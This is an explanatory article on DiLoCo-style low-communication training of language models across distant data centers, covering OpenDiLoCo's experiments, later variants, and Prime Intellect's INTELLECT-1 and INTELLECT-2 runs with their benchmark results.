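# Prime Intellect's OpenDiLoCo: training a language model across continents with little communication

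## How can one model be trained on computers joined only by the internet?

OpenDiLoCo, which the startup Prime Intellect published in July 2024, is open-source software for training one language model on distant computers connected only by the internet. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) used it to train a 1.1-billion-parameter model on machines in Canada, Finland and two US states. The machines worked independently for about 67 minutes between exchanges. People outside machine learning argue about OpenDiLoCo because those who think about AI regulation often assume that a powerful model must be trained on a large computing cluster, which a government can find and monitor.

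The underlying method, Distributed Low-Communication training, came from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) had described it eight months earlier in *DiLoCo*.

### Why ordinary training stays in one building

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts these numbers in many small steps. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many processors, divides each step into three parts. First, a forward pass runs a batch of text through the model to make predictions. Then a backward pass computes the gradient, which has one number for each weight, measuring how the prediction error would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally, an optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.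 The simplest optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the gradient multiplied by a small constant, the learning rate.

Training a large model on one processor would take far too long, so developers divide the training text among many workers, each a machine or cluster that holds a full copy of the model. In this method, called data parallelism, each worker computes a gradient on its own share of the text. The workers then exchange gradients in an all-reduce, which gives each of them the average. Since they all apply the same average, their copies stay identical. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, still treats data parallelism as the default and advises other ways of dividing the work only when the model is too large for the memory.

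Training over the internet is slow because the workers have to exchange the gradient at every step, and the gradient is as big as the model. Prime Intellect's *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024) gives the arithmetic. At two bytes per number, a model with a billion weights has a gradient of 2 gigabytes, which takes at least 16 seconds to send over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. InfiniBand, the cabling inside many AI clusters, reaches 800 gigabits per second and could send it in about a fiftieth of a second. DeepMind's training runs lasted 88,000 steps. At 16 seconds a step, the transfers alone would take more than 16 days, and the processors would be idle for most of that time.

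Engineers can hide part of this delay. The backward pass works from the last layer of the model to the first, so the machines can send the gradients of the late layers while they are still computing those of the early ones. But this can hide only about as much transfer time as there is computation time, and Douillard and colleagues estimate that standard training exchanges gradients every few hundred milliseconds. Because the machines work in lockstep, one broken machine also halts all the others. Foreman's rule of thumb is that a machine fails about once a year, so a job that uses 16,000 machines would have about 44 failures a day.

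Two obvious ways to get more computing done per exchange are for workers to process more text before each update, or to make several updates between exchanges. The first stops helping fairly soon. Foreman notes that beyond a certain batch size, doubling the batch no longer halves the number of steps, and training becomes unstable. DiLoCo instead has each worker make several updates between exchanges.

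### Averaging models instead of gradients

The second option is older than today's language models. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed it at Google for mobile phones, which hold private data and upload it slowly. They started from a small algebraic fact. Suppose k workers share the weights θ, and worker i computes the gradient gᵢ. With learning rate η,

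(1/k) Σ (θ − η gᵢ) = θ − η · (1/k) Σ gᵢ

On the left, each worker takes its own step and the group averages the resulting models. On the right, the group averages the gradients and takes one step together. The result is the same, so each worker can also take two steps, or a hundred, before the group averages the models, a method called federated averaging.

After the first step the equality no longer holds, because each worker now computes gradients at slightly different weights. The average of several separately trained networks can be arbitrarily bad. McMahan and colleagues tested this on two small networks that recognize handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was bad when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full dataset than either network alone. Federated averaging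 therefore starts every worker from the same weights in each round.

Outside of phones, the same scheme is called local SGD. In *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, Stich (2018) proved that it needs no more gradient computations than ordinary data parallelism, up to constant factors, while reducing the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps. The proof covers only bowl-shaped error surfaces with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have, and experimental results were mixed. A large 2021 study of image classifiers, which Douillard and colleagues cite, had found that local SGD "encounters challenges at scale".

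### DiLoCo step by step

DiLoCo keeps the loop of federated averaging and changes the two update rules in it. An inner optimizer updates each worker's own copy, and an outer optimizer updates the shared model. One round goes as follows:

1. Copy the shared weights θ_old to k workers, each with its own share of the training text.
2. Let each worker train alone for H steps, the local steps, and arrive at its own weights θᵢ. The inner optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice for language models, which adjusts the step size of each weight according to that weight's past gradients.
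3. Have each worker subtract its new weights from the old ones. The difference, θ_old − θᵢ, is its pseudo-gradient. An all-reduce averages them: Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ_old − θᵢ).
4. Update the shared weights with Nesterov momentum, the outer optimizer. It keeps a running total u of past pseudo-gradients and computes u_new = β·u_old + Δ, then θ_new = θ_old − α(Δ + β·u_new).
5. Start again from θ_new.

DeepMind settled on H = 500, an outer learning rate α of 0.7 and a momentum β of 0.9. The workers exchange only the pseudo-gradients. Each worker keeps its own AdamW records of past gradients, because sharing them too would have tripled the traffic, and Douillard and colleagues saw no significant gain from doing so.

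DiLoCo reduces to older methods at particular settings. With α = 1 and β = 0, the outer step replaces the shared model with the plain average of the workers' models, which is federated averaging. With H = 1 and SGD as the inner optimizer, DiLoCo becomes data parallelism with a large batch. With AdamW instead of SGD, the result is slightly different because each worker rescales its gradient before the averaging. If H covers the entire run, the workers combine their models only once, at the end.

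A model with a single weight shows what the outer optimizer does. Let the shared weight be 1.00, and let two workers finish their local steps at 0.80 and 0.90. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.20 and 0.10, so Δ = 0.15. Plain averaging puts the new shared weight at 0.85, halfway between the two. For Nesterov momentum, the formula in the documentation of PyTorch's *SGD* sets the running total to Δ in the first round, and the new weight is

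1 − 0.7 × (0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 0.8005

The shared weight has moved past the average and landed almost exactly where the more distant worker stopped. If each later round also gave a Δ of 0.15, the steps would grow towards 1.05, seven times the step plain averaging would take. If the second Δ were −0.15 instead, the running total would shrink to −0.015. Momentum therefore enlarges movements that persist from round to round and largely cancels those that reverse.

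Each worker's movement depends partly on the particular text it happened to draw. Averaging removes some of that noise, so the average direction is more reliable than any one worker's, and stepping past the point the workers reached is a reasonable bet. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical support for this. Momentum multiplies the effective outer learning rate by 1/(1 − β), which gives the factor of seven (0.7 divided by 0.1). In their analysis, an outer rate above 1 can make up for an inner learning rate that is too small, but not for one that is too large. A rate below 1 is better when noise dominates, as it may late in training. Their proofs again assume bowl-shaped error surfaces, but they also trained language models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters, and Nesterov momentum consistently beat plain averaging.

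Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, found that the outer step improves training even with a single worker, when there is nothing to average, so its benefit has little to do with the distance between computers. They attribute most of DiLoCo's strength to the outer step's momentum. But Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, showed for simplified problems that higher momentum leaves less room for noise before training diverges. Adding workers can restore stability, but the number required may grow exponentially with the number of local steps.

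### What DeepMind measured in 2023

The main experiment used a model of 150 million parameters and C4, a large collection of web text. Douillard and colleagues first trained the model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. From that checkpoint, eight workers each ran 128 rounds of 500 local steps, for a total of 88,000 steps. To make the task harder, the team sorted the text by similarity so each worker saw a different kind.

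They scored the results by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 15 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 15 equally likely next words.

| Method | Time | Compute and data | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | none | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, 8× batch | 1× | 8× | every step | 15.30 |
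| DiLoCo, 8 workers | 1× | 8× | every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8× as many updates | 8× | 8× | none | 14.72 |

With the same compute and 500 times less communication, DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism. This supports the conclusion that training for 500 steps without communicating did little or no harm at this size, but it doesn't show that rare exchanges are better than frequent ones. The data-parallel run had no outer momentum, which Kallusky and colleagues later found to help by itself. Douillard and colleagues also searched over settings for the outer optimizer but list only one inner learning rate, and a batch eight times larger often needs a different one.

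The last row of the table shows that a single worker using the same compute, but making eight times as many updates in sequence, produces a better model, though it takes eight times as long. DiLoCo is faster, but its model improves less per arithmetic operation and per page of text. Douillard and colleagues attribute this to the outer updates, which in effect use too large a batch.

They then varied the number of local steps between exchanges from 50 to 2,000. More frequent exchanges gave better models, but the differences were small. With 1,000 local steps, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than with 50, for a twentieth of the communication. Going below 500 steps improved the model little despite the extra traffic. The method also worked with unreliable connections, which is important for training over the internet, where links do fail. When each worker had a 50% chance of missing any given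 exchange, perplexity rose by 2.1% in the harder setting where the workers' texts differed. A worker that missed an exchange continued from its own weights.

Adding workers helped much less. Each worker took a fixed number of steps, so a larger group used more text and more compute in total. Perplexity was 15.18 with four workers, 15.02 with eight, 14.91 with sixteen and 14.96 with sixty-four. Going from eight workers to sixty-four multiplied the compute by eight and improved perplexity by 0.06. These results support using DiLoCo to link a handful of sites, but not to pool thousands of home computers.

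The workers also had to run at similar speeds, because the all-reduce waits for the slowest one. Later variants address this, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) continues that work.

Memory sets a harder limit, because every worker must hold the whole model, as in basic data parallelism. Hugging Face estimates that the weights, gradients and AdamW records take about 16 gigabytes per billion parameters. At that rate, a model of 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 on an H100, a common Nvidia training chip. A model of 405 billion parameters needs 6,480 gigabytes, the full memory of 81 H100s, before counting the intermediate results of each pass. A worker can be a cluster that splits the model among its own processors. DiLoCo therefore reduces communication between sites, but for a large model each site still needs many chips with fast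 links among them.

DeepMind had also tested DiLoCo only on models of up to 400 million parameters, when the leading language models were about a thousand times bigger. Douillard and colleagues suspected that DiLoCo would work better on larger models, reasoning that these interfere less with one another when averaged. Their results support this only weakly. The improvement over a single worker grew from 4.3% at 60 million parameters to 7.45% at 150 million, but only to 7.49% at 400 million.

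## What did OpenDiLoCo reproduce, and what did it add?

Jaghouar and colleagues repeated DeepMind's main experiment, tried the method on a model nearly three times as large as DeepMind's largest, and then ran it over ordinary internet connections between two continents. They also released two versions of their code.

The shorter version is 180 lines long and uses PyTorch, a standard library for programming neural networks. For the outer step, it passes the averaged pseudo-gradient to PyTorch's ordinary SGD optimizer. This version is easy to read and check, but it doesn't work over the internet because its communication software can't reach machines behind the routers that let many computers share one address.

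The other version uses Hivemind, an open-source library for training on poorly connected computers. The workers find each other through a directory they hold jointly, so the run needs no master node to coordinate them. A worker can join mid-run, and training continues if one drops out. Jaghouar and colleagues also say that a single worker could be a cluster of hundreds of machines, which a large model would need, but they report no test of this. In their 1.1-billion-parameter DiLoCo runs, each worker was one machine with eight H100 chips. Each chip held the whole model because Hivemind's averaging code didn't work with a model split among chips.

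### The replication and the larger model

For the replication, Prime Intellect trained a 150-million-parameter model on C4 with eight workers, 500 local steps and DeepMind's settings for the outer optimizer. The table also includes its runs with the larger model, which used four workers and half as many steps.

| Model | Method | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million, 88,000 steps | One worker | none | 16.17 |
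| | Data parallelism, 8× batch | every step | 13.68 |
| | DiLoCo, 8 workers | every 500 steps | 13.73 |
| 1.1 billion, 44,000 steps | One worker | none | 11.85 |
| | Data parallelism, 4× batch | every step | 10.52 |
| | DiLoCo, 4 workers | every 125 steps | 10.76 |
| | DiLoCo, 4 workers | every 500 steps | 11.14 |

At 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity within 0.4% of data parallelism's while communicating 500 times less. Data parallelism with eight times the compute lowered perplexity by 2.49 compared with a single worker, and DiLoCo achieved 98% of that reduction. Jaghouar and colleagues report only one run per setup, so the difference of 0.05 between the two methods may well be noise. They write in a figure caption that DiLoCo beat data parallelism, but their results table shows DiLoCo slightly behind.

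This supports DeepMind's main finding, but the perplexities are not comparable between the two studies. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a Llama-style model from scratch, while Douillard and colleagues used the Chinchilla design and started with 24,000 steps of ordinary training. Even plain data parallelism, which doesn't use DiLoCo, scored 15.30 in DeepMind's experiment and 13.68 in this one. It makes more sense to compare the methods within each study. DeepMind's DiLoCo run matched data parallelism after about 64,000 steps, whereas OpenDiLoCo's matched it only at the very end. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that DeepMind's initial ordinary training explains this difference.

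DiLoCo did less well with the larger model. With 500 local steps, its perplexity was 5.9% higher than with data parallelism, and it achieved only about half of data parallelism's improvement over a single worker. With 125 local steps, the perplexity difference fell to 2.3%.

Jaghouar and colleagues blame the amount of text processed between exchanges. Each worker processed 2,048 passages per step, four times as many as in the replication, so 500 local steps covered about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 262 million. Using 125 local steps brought the amount back to 262 million. The 500-step run was catching up near the end, and they thought it might have matched data parallelism after 88,000 steps, but they stopped at 44,000. Another possible cause is the outer learning rate, which they left at 0.7. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language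 Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, later found that the best outer rate rises with the number of local steps, so 0.7 may have been too low for 500.

Jaghouar and colleagues also tried sending the pseudo-gradients as 16-bit numbers (FP16) instead of 32-bit ones, which halves the traffic. The lower precision made no noticeable difference to perplexity, either with eight workers and 500 local steps or with four workers and 50 local steps.

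### Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware

For the run across continents, Jaghouar and colleagues used four machines with eight H100s each, from four cloud companies, in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. The connections between them carried 127 to 935 megabits per second, hundreds to thousands of times less than InfiniBand. The workers trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model for 500 local steps, which took about 67.5 minutes (4,050 seconds), and the exchange that followed took an average of 300 seconds. The exchange therefore took 300 / (4,050 + 300) = 6.9% of the time.

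The slowest link roughly accounts for those 300 seconds. In Charles and colleagues' formula, each worker in an all-reduce among k workers sends 2(1 − 1/k) times the size of the model, or 1.5 times for four workers. At two bytes per weight, that is 3.3 gigabytes, which takes about 210 seconds to send at 127 megabits per second.

Data parallelism would have been impractical on these connections. Each step took about 8.1 seconds, so with a 300-second exchange after every step, the processors would have been busy 8.1 / 308.1 = 2.6% of the time. A run of 44,000 steps would have taken about 157 days, compared with four and a half days for DiLoCo. Sending gradients during the backward pass would have saved at most 8 of the 300 seconds per step.

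Jaghouar and colleagues report 90–95% compute utilization, the share of running time that the processors spend training rather than waiting for communication. The machines had the same chips but may have differed in processor cores and memory, so some finished their 500 steps early and waited for the rest. The 6.9% doesn't include this wait, so utilization on the fastest machine was lower than that figure suggests. Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how long the wait was.

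OpenDiLoCo also reports no final perplexity for this run, so the run is evidence about speed, not model quality. The distance between workers doesn't change the training computation, so the model was probably on course to be about as good as the 500-step one in the table, which was worse than the 125-step one. With 125 local steps, the workers would have stopped every 17 minutes, and the exchanges would have taken 23% of the time. OpenDiLoCo's best utilization and best perplexity at this size therefore come from different settings.

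### More workers use compute less efficiently

Jaghouar and colleagues also varied the number of workers training the smaller model. As in DeepMind's experiments, more workers produced a better model when each worker took the same number of steps. But for the same total compute, several DiLoCo workers at first did worse than a single machine or data parallelism. In the main experiment, eight workers were still well behind data parallelism after 44,000 steps, and Jaghouar and colleagues recommend using four for a run of that length.

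In an abstract for a workshop at ICML 2024, a machine learning conference, Jaghouar and colleagues wrote that DiLoCo is "not necessarily a low-communication replacement for Distributed Data Parallel training", because it uses compute less efficiently over fewer steps. The full paper's abstract leaves out this warning and gives a figure of 90–95% utilization, which is not in the workshop abstract. The workshop abstract mentions four countries, though the machines listed in the paper were in three. Its caution still makes it the better summary of these experiments, because utilization measures how busy the processors are, and they can be busy while improving the model more slowly than they would under data parallelism.

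Charles and colleagues at Google measured more carefully how much adding workers hurts performance. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and searched for the best learning rates and batch size for each size and method. For a given model size, every method trained on the same amount of text, 20 tokens per parameter, so extra workers split the text rather than adding more. They then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how much DiLoCo's loss, the logarithm of perplexity, differed from that of data parallelism. Negative numbers mean DiLoCo was better.

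| Parameters | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not run |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

The penalty for using more workers shrank steadily as the models grew to 2.4 billion parameters. The trend is less clear for larger models, because the penalty with four workers was slightly larger at 10 billion parameters than at 4 billion. The results in the first column agree with Kallusky and colleagues' findings for a single worker.

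However, these workers exchanged every 30 steps rather than every 500. Over OpenDiLoCo's connections, each exchange would have taken five minutes and the 30 steps between exchanges about four, so the processors would have been busy less than half the time. Charles and colleagues also tried up to 300 local steps. The loss rose with the number of local steps, but less for larger models, which is encouraging for training over slow links.

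In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI used these results to estimate that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 workers would need about six times the compute of ordinary training, because 10,000 is roughly 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 is about 6. Epoch AI presents this as a naive extrapolation.

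The factor of 1.5 may be too high for larger models. In the trend that Charles and colleagues fitted for data parallelism, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. The amount of text grows in proportion to N, so compute C grows as N², and loss is proportional to C^−0.0477. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 2.351 with eight workers and 2.326 with data parallelism. The equivalent loss of compute is

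(2.351 / 2.326)^(1/0.0477) ≈ 1.25

For thousands of workers the uncertainty is much greater, since the estimate of six rests on experiments with at most eight.

### Training without the wait

OpenDiLoCo's workers also lose time in every round because they wait for the slowest worker and then for the exchange. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) try to shorten the exchange by dividing the model into three-layer fragments and sending one at a time. For example, if there are two fragments and each is exchanged every 100 local steps, the workers exchange one at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. The total traffic stays the same, but a model with 24 layers needs only an eighth of the peak bandwidth.

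The workers also keep training during the exchange. Each one sends its fragment, trains for a few more steps, and then blends the updated fragment with the weights it has changed since. The update is slightly out of date by then, but delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Finally, the workers compress each number they send to 4 bits, which leaves only its sign and a rough magnitude but did not make the model worse.

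Douillard, Donchev and colleagues tested the combination on a 1-billion-parameter model with 250 billion tokens of text and 100 local steps. Streaming DiLoCo and data parallelism both reached a loss of 2.45, but data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. Exchanging less often reduced the total by a factor of 100, and compression reduced it by another factor of four. They estimate that over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, 6.75 hours of training would take 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours with data parallelism. Their main experiments used only two workers, so they reveal little about the downsides of adding more.

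Streaming DiLoCo still relies on an all-reduce that every worker must join. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* that one failed link can abort it. In some versions of their alternative, workers average their updates with random partners, so a missed exchange only makes the copies of the model differ slightly more.

Google's own solution to slow and broken machines is Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from the workers, applies the outer step and sends back the result while the workers keep training. The syncer can proceed once one worker has sent its fragment, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It also gives more weight to workers that have processed more text.

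*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tested the brief wait when training a 2-billion-parameter model with eight workers on a mix of faster and slower chips. When the syncer waited for all eight workers, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Waiting for only one kept them doing useful work 100% of the time, but the average score on text benchmarks fell from 54.4% to 51.4%. With the brief extra wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 55.3%.

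Every worker depends on the syncer, so this design is best suited to multi-site training, in which one organization trains a model across several of its data centers. It is less suited to decentralized training, in which independent parties contribute computers over the internet. OpenDiLoCo had avoided a central machine for that reason.

The headline results in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) combine real training with simulations. In the speed test, which was real, eight workers in four US regions trained a 12-billion-parameter model over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. They give no benchmark scores for this model.

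The quality results are also real, but they come from other models, based on Google's Gemma 4. Douillard reports a benchmark average of 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for data parallelism. In a separate comparison in the paper, Decoupled DiLoCo was about level on text but behind on images, by 2.1 points at 5 billion parameters and 0.9 points at 9 billion. At 2 billion parameters, going from 8 to 16 workers left the text average unchanged but lowered the image average from 37.6% to 33.6%. The team also acknowledges that Acker and colleagues found in 2025 that their own version of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism.

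The bandwidth and reliability figures come from simulations. Douillard reports that Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 gigabits per second for eight data centers, compared with 198 for data parallelism. For reliability, the team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails somewhere every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo kept 88% of the chips' time productive, compared with 27% for data parallelism. The fairer comparison is with a form of data parallelism that drops failed machines and continues with the rest, which kept 58% productive. The team also trained real models under the simulated failures, and the models' benchmark averages barely changed.

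## How did OpenDiLoCo lead to INTELLECT-1, and how did that run turn out?

Three months after publishing OpenDiLoCo, Prime Intellect began using the same method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines in North America, Europe and Asia. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe the run and PRIME, the software they wrote for it, in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*.

### From 1 billion to 10 billion parameters

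OpenDiLoCo's software needed the whole model to fit on each chip. At Hugging Face's rate of 16 bytes per parameter, training a 10-billion-parameter model takes about 160 gigabytes, twice the memory of an H100. PRIME instead splits the model among the eight H100s in each machine, which have 640 gigabytes in total and are connected by fast links. It uses DiLoCo only between machines. Each chip exchanges its part of the pseudo-gradient with the chips that hold the same part in other machines. This opens several connections between machines at once, which seemed to increase the bandwidth.

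The pseudo-gradients were also ten times larger, so the team compressed them to 8-bit integers. For each block of weights, PRIME divides the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 equal buckets and sends each value's bucket number instead of the exact value. Rounding errors would build up if the machines added the compressed numbers directly, so each machine converts what it receives back to 32 bits, adds its own numbers, and compresses the sum again before passing it on. PyTorch's functions were too slow for this, so the team wrote C++ code that did the conversion more than 60 times faster.

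Prime Intellect's figure of 400 times less communication than data parallelism combines two reductions. Communicating every 100 local steps instead of every step gives a factor of 100, and sending 8 bits per number instead of 32 gives a factor of 4. Many data-parallel runs send 16-bit gradients, and the reduction compared with those would be 200 times. The launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, also reported smaller experiments with 500 local steps, which raised the factor to 2,000. Prime Intellect chose 100 steps for the real run as the conservative option, which makes sense given that OpenDiLoCo's 1.1-billion-parameter model had done clearly worse with 500 steps than with 125.

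The machines exchanged their numbers in a ring, each one sending to the next, so the slowest link limited the speed of the whole exchange. With two machines in America and two in Europe, the order determines whether the ring crosses the Atlantic two or four times. Fourteen machines can form about three billion rings. In the first few days, fast connections also sometimes became slow for no apparent reason. The team added a background program that kept measuring the bandwidth between every pair of machines and looked for the ring whose slowest link was as fast as possible.

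PRIME also had to handle machines joining and leaving during the run. Each machine sent a heartbeat signal every two seconds, and the system removed any machine that sent none for six seconds. If a machine failed during an exchange, the others retried the exchange without it. Prime Intellect had planned to let a new machine download the current model while the rest kept training. This worked, but the new machine's loss jumped slightly in its first steps, so the team instead paused the whole run for the 30 to 60 minutes the download took. These pauses were infrequent because new machines joined only every few days.

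### Forty-two days of training

The run lasted from 10 October to 22 November 2024 and used 1 trillion tokens of text, more than half of it from educational web pages. It started with 4 machines and grew to as many as 14, or 112 H100s, in up to eight data centers. Thirty companies and individuals contributed computing time. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training the 10-billion-parameter model took about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

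Each round consisted of 38 minutes of training followed by an exchange, whose length depended on how far apart the machines were:

| Location of machines | Median exchange | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

At launch, Prime Intellect expected exchanges to take less than a minute and utilization to be 98%. The global exchanges took about eight times as long, and some took twice the median time. Jaghouar and colleagues report an average of about 10 minutes for global exchanges, which would put utilization at 79%.

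These percentages cover only the regular cycle of training and exchanging. Judging by its step count, the run seems to have lost much more time in other ways. The final phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, so the run had roughly 93,000 steps. At 38 minutes per 100 steps, those would take about 25 days, and the exchanges would add at most about five more if each took the global median of 469 seconds. The run lasted 42 days. Pauses for new machines, crashes and restarts presumably account for most of the remaining 12 days or more. The machines spent about 60% of the 42 days training.

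Training became unstable during one of those interruptions, when 4 of 12 machines dropped out at the same time, and the team went back to a saved checkpoint. DeepMind's simulated workers had each missed half of their exchanges with little harm, but they kept training in the meantime and shared that work when they returned. The four machines' unshared work was lost when they dropped out.

### Many contributors, one coordinator

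Independent parties supplied the computers for INTELLECT-1, but the run was more centralized than OpenDiLoCo, which had no master node. PRIME relied on a master key-value store, a small central database that received the heartbeats and tracked which machines were in the run.

All the machines also joined one virtual private network, run through the commercial service Tailscale, because PRIME's communication library, Gloo, works only on private networks. This network was a bottleneck between continents, and Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that a library that works over public internet addresses, as Hivemind does, would have been faster. Anyone could follow the run on a public dashboard.

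Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, reserve "decentralised" for training without a central coordinating entity. They use INTELLECT-1 as their example, but write that no training protocol was fully decentralised by mid-2025. INTELLECT-1 wasn't, because Prime Intellect chose the data and settings, admitted the machines and decided when to restart.

### How good is the model?

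Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with open models that other developers had trained in ordinary clusters. MMLU contains exam questions with four options, so guessing scores 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. The compute column uses the same figure of six operations per parameter per token.

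| Model | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion) | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| MPT-7B | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 26.8 | 77.4 | 46.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 |

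INTELLECT-1 did slightly better than LLaMA-7B on the two tests of school knowledge and clearly worse on HellaSwag. That is a modest result for a model with more parameters and about 40% more compute, especially since public training text had improved after the LLaMA and MPT models came out in 2023. The large share of educational text in INTELLECT-1's training data may explain part of the difference between the tests, because it probably helps more with exam questions than with the everyday scenes in HellaSwag.

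The table can't show how much DiLoCo hurt INTELLECT-1's performance, because the models also differ in data, design and age. To measure that effect, Prime Intellect would have had to train the same model on the same text in one cluster, which it didn't do. In *INTELLECT-1 Release*, its announcement of the finished model, the company described "comparable performance at the 10B scale", but it had no 10-billion-parameter baseline to compare with. The best evidence at this size is still the small penalty that Charles and colleagues measured, but INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 workers instead of four and synchronized them every 100 steps instead of every 30.

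Epoch AI instead compared INTELLECT-1 with a model that took a similar amount of compute. From published benchmark results, it estimated that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Alibaba model from around the same time, and took this as a sign that the loss of quality was modest. The comparison is rough, since INTELLECT-1 is a general model and Qwen2.5-Coder specializes in code. It may also understate the loss. To use that much compute, a model with 1.5 billion parameters must have trained on nearly 7 trillion tokens. Training such a small model for that long keeps it cheap to run but is usually an inefficient use of compute. With 10 billion parameters and the same compute, INTELLECT-1 should have been more capable if its data and methods were equally good.

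Prime Intellect also released a version trained further, with help from the company Arcee AI, to follow instructions. It scored much higher, reaching 49.9 on MMLU and rising from 8.1 to 38.6 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. These gains are little evidence about DiLoCo, because the team trained this version partly to imitate the outputs of Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model that Meta had trained in its own clusters.

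### INTELLECT-2 turns to reinforcement learning

For its next model, Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication. The model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) applied this method to QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, using math and programming problems.

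They divided the work between two groups of computers. In each round, contributors' machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems. A trusted central cluster then scored each answer against the others for the same problem and updated the weights. Machines that generate answers don't need to communicate with each other. They occasionally download new weights and send back text, which is tiny compared with the weights, whereas a DiLoCo worker has to send an update for the entire model.

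Sending 62 gigabytes of weights to all the machines took an average of 14 minutes, but the machines didn't have to wait, because they kept generating answers with an older version of the model. Answers from a model two updates old are still useful, since a correct solution is correct whichever version of the model produced it. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewards rose just as fast when the answers came from versions up to four updates old.

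Generating answers took about 4.5 times as much compute as the updates, so contributors did more than 80% of the computation. The share was this high partly because the system discarded problems whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong and generated answers to other problems instead. It could learn nothing from the discarded ones. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines. Some could be consumer hardware, because generating text needs less memory than training.

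Since anyone could join, Prime Intellect also had to guard against cheating, such as contributors running a smaller, cheaper model. Each machine had to submit a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with its answers. A trusted validator could redo those calculations up to 100 times faster than the machine had generated the text, and the system expelled contributors whose fingerprints didn't match. The program that assigned the work was also centralized.

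The system worked, but the model barely improved:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

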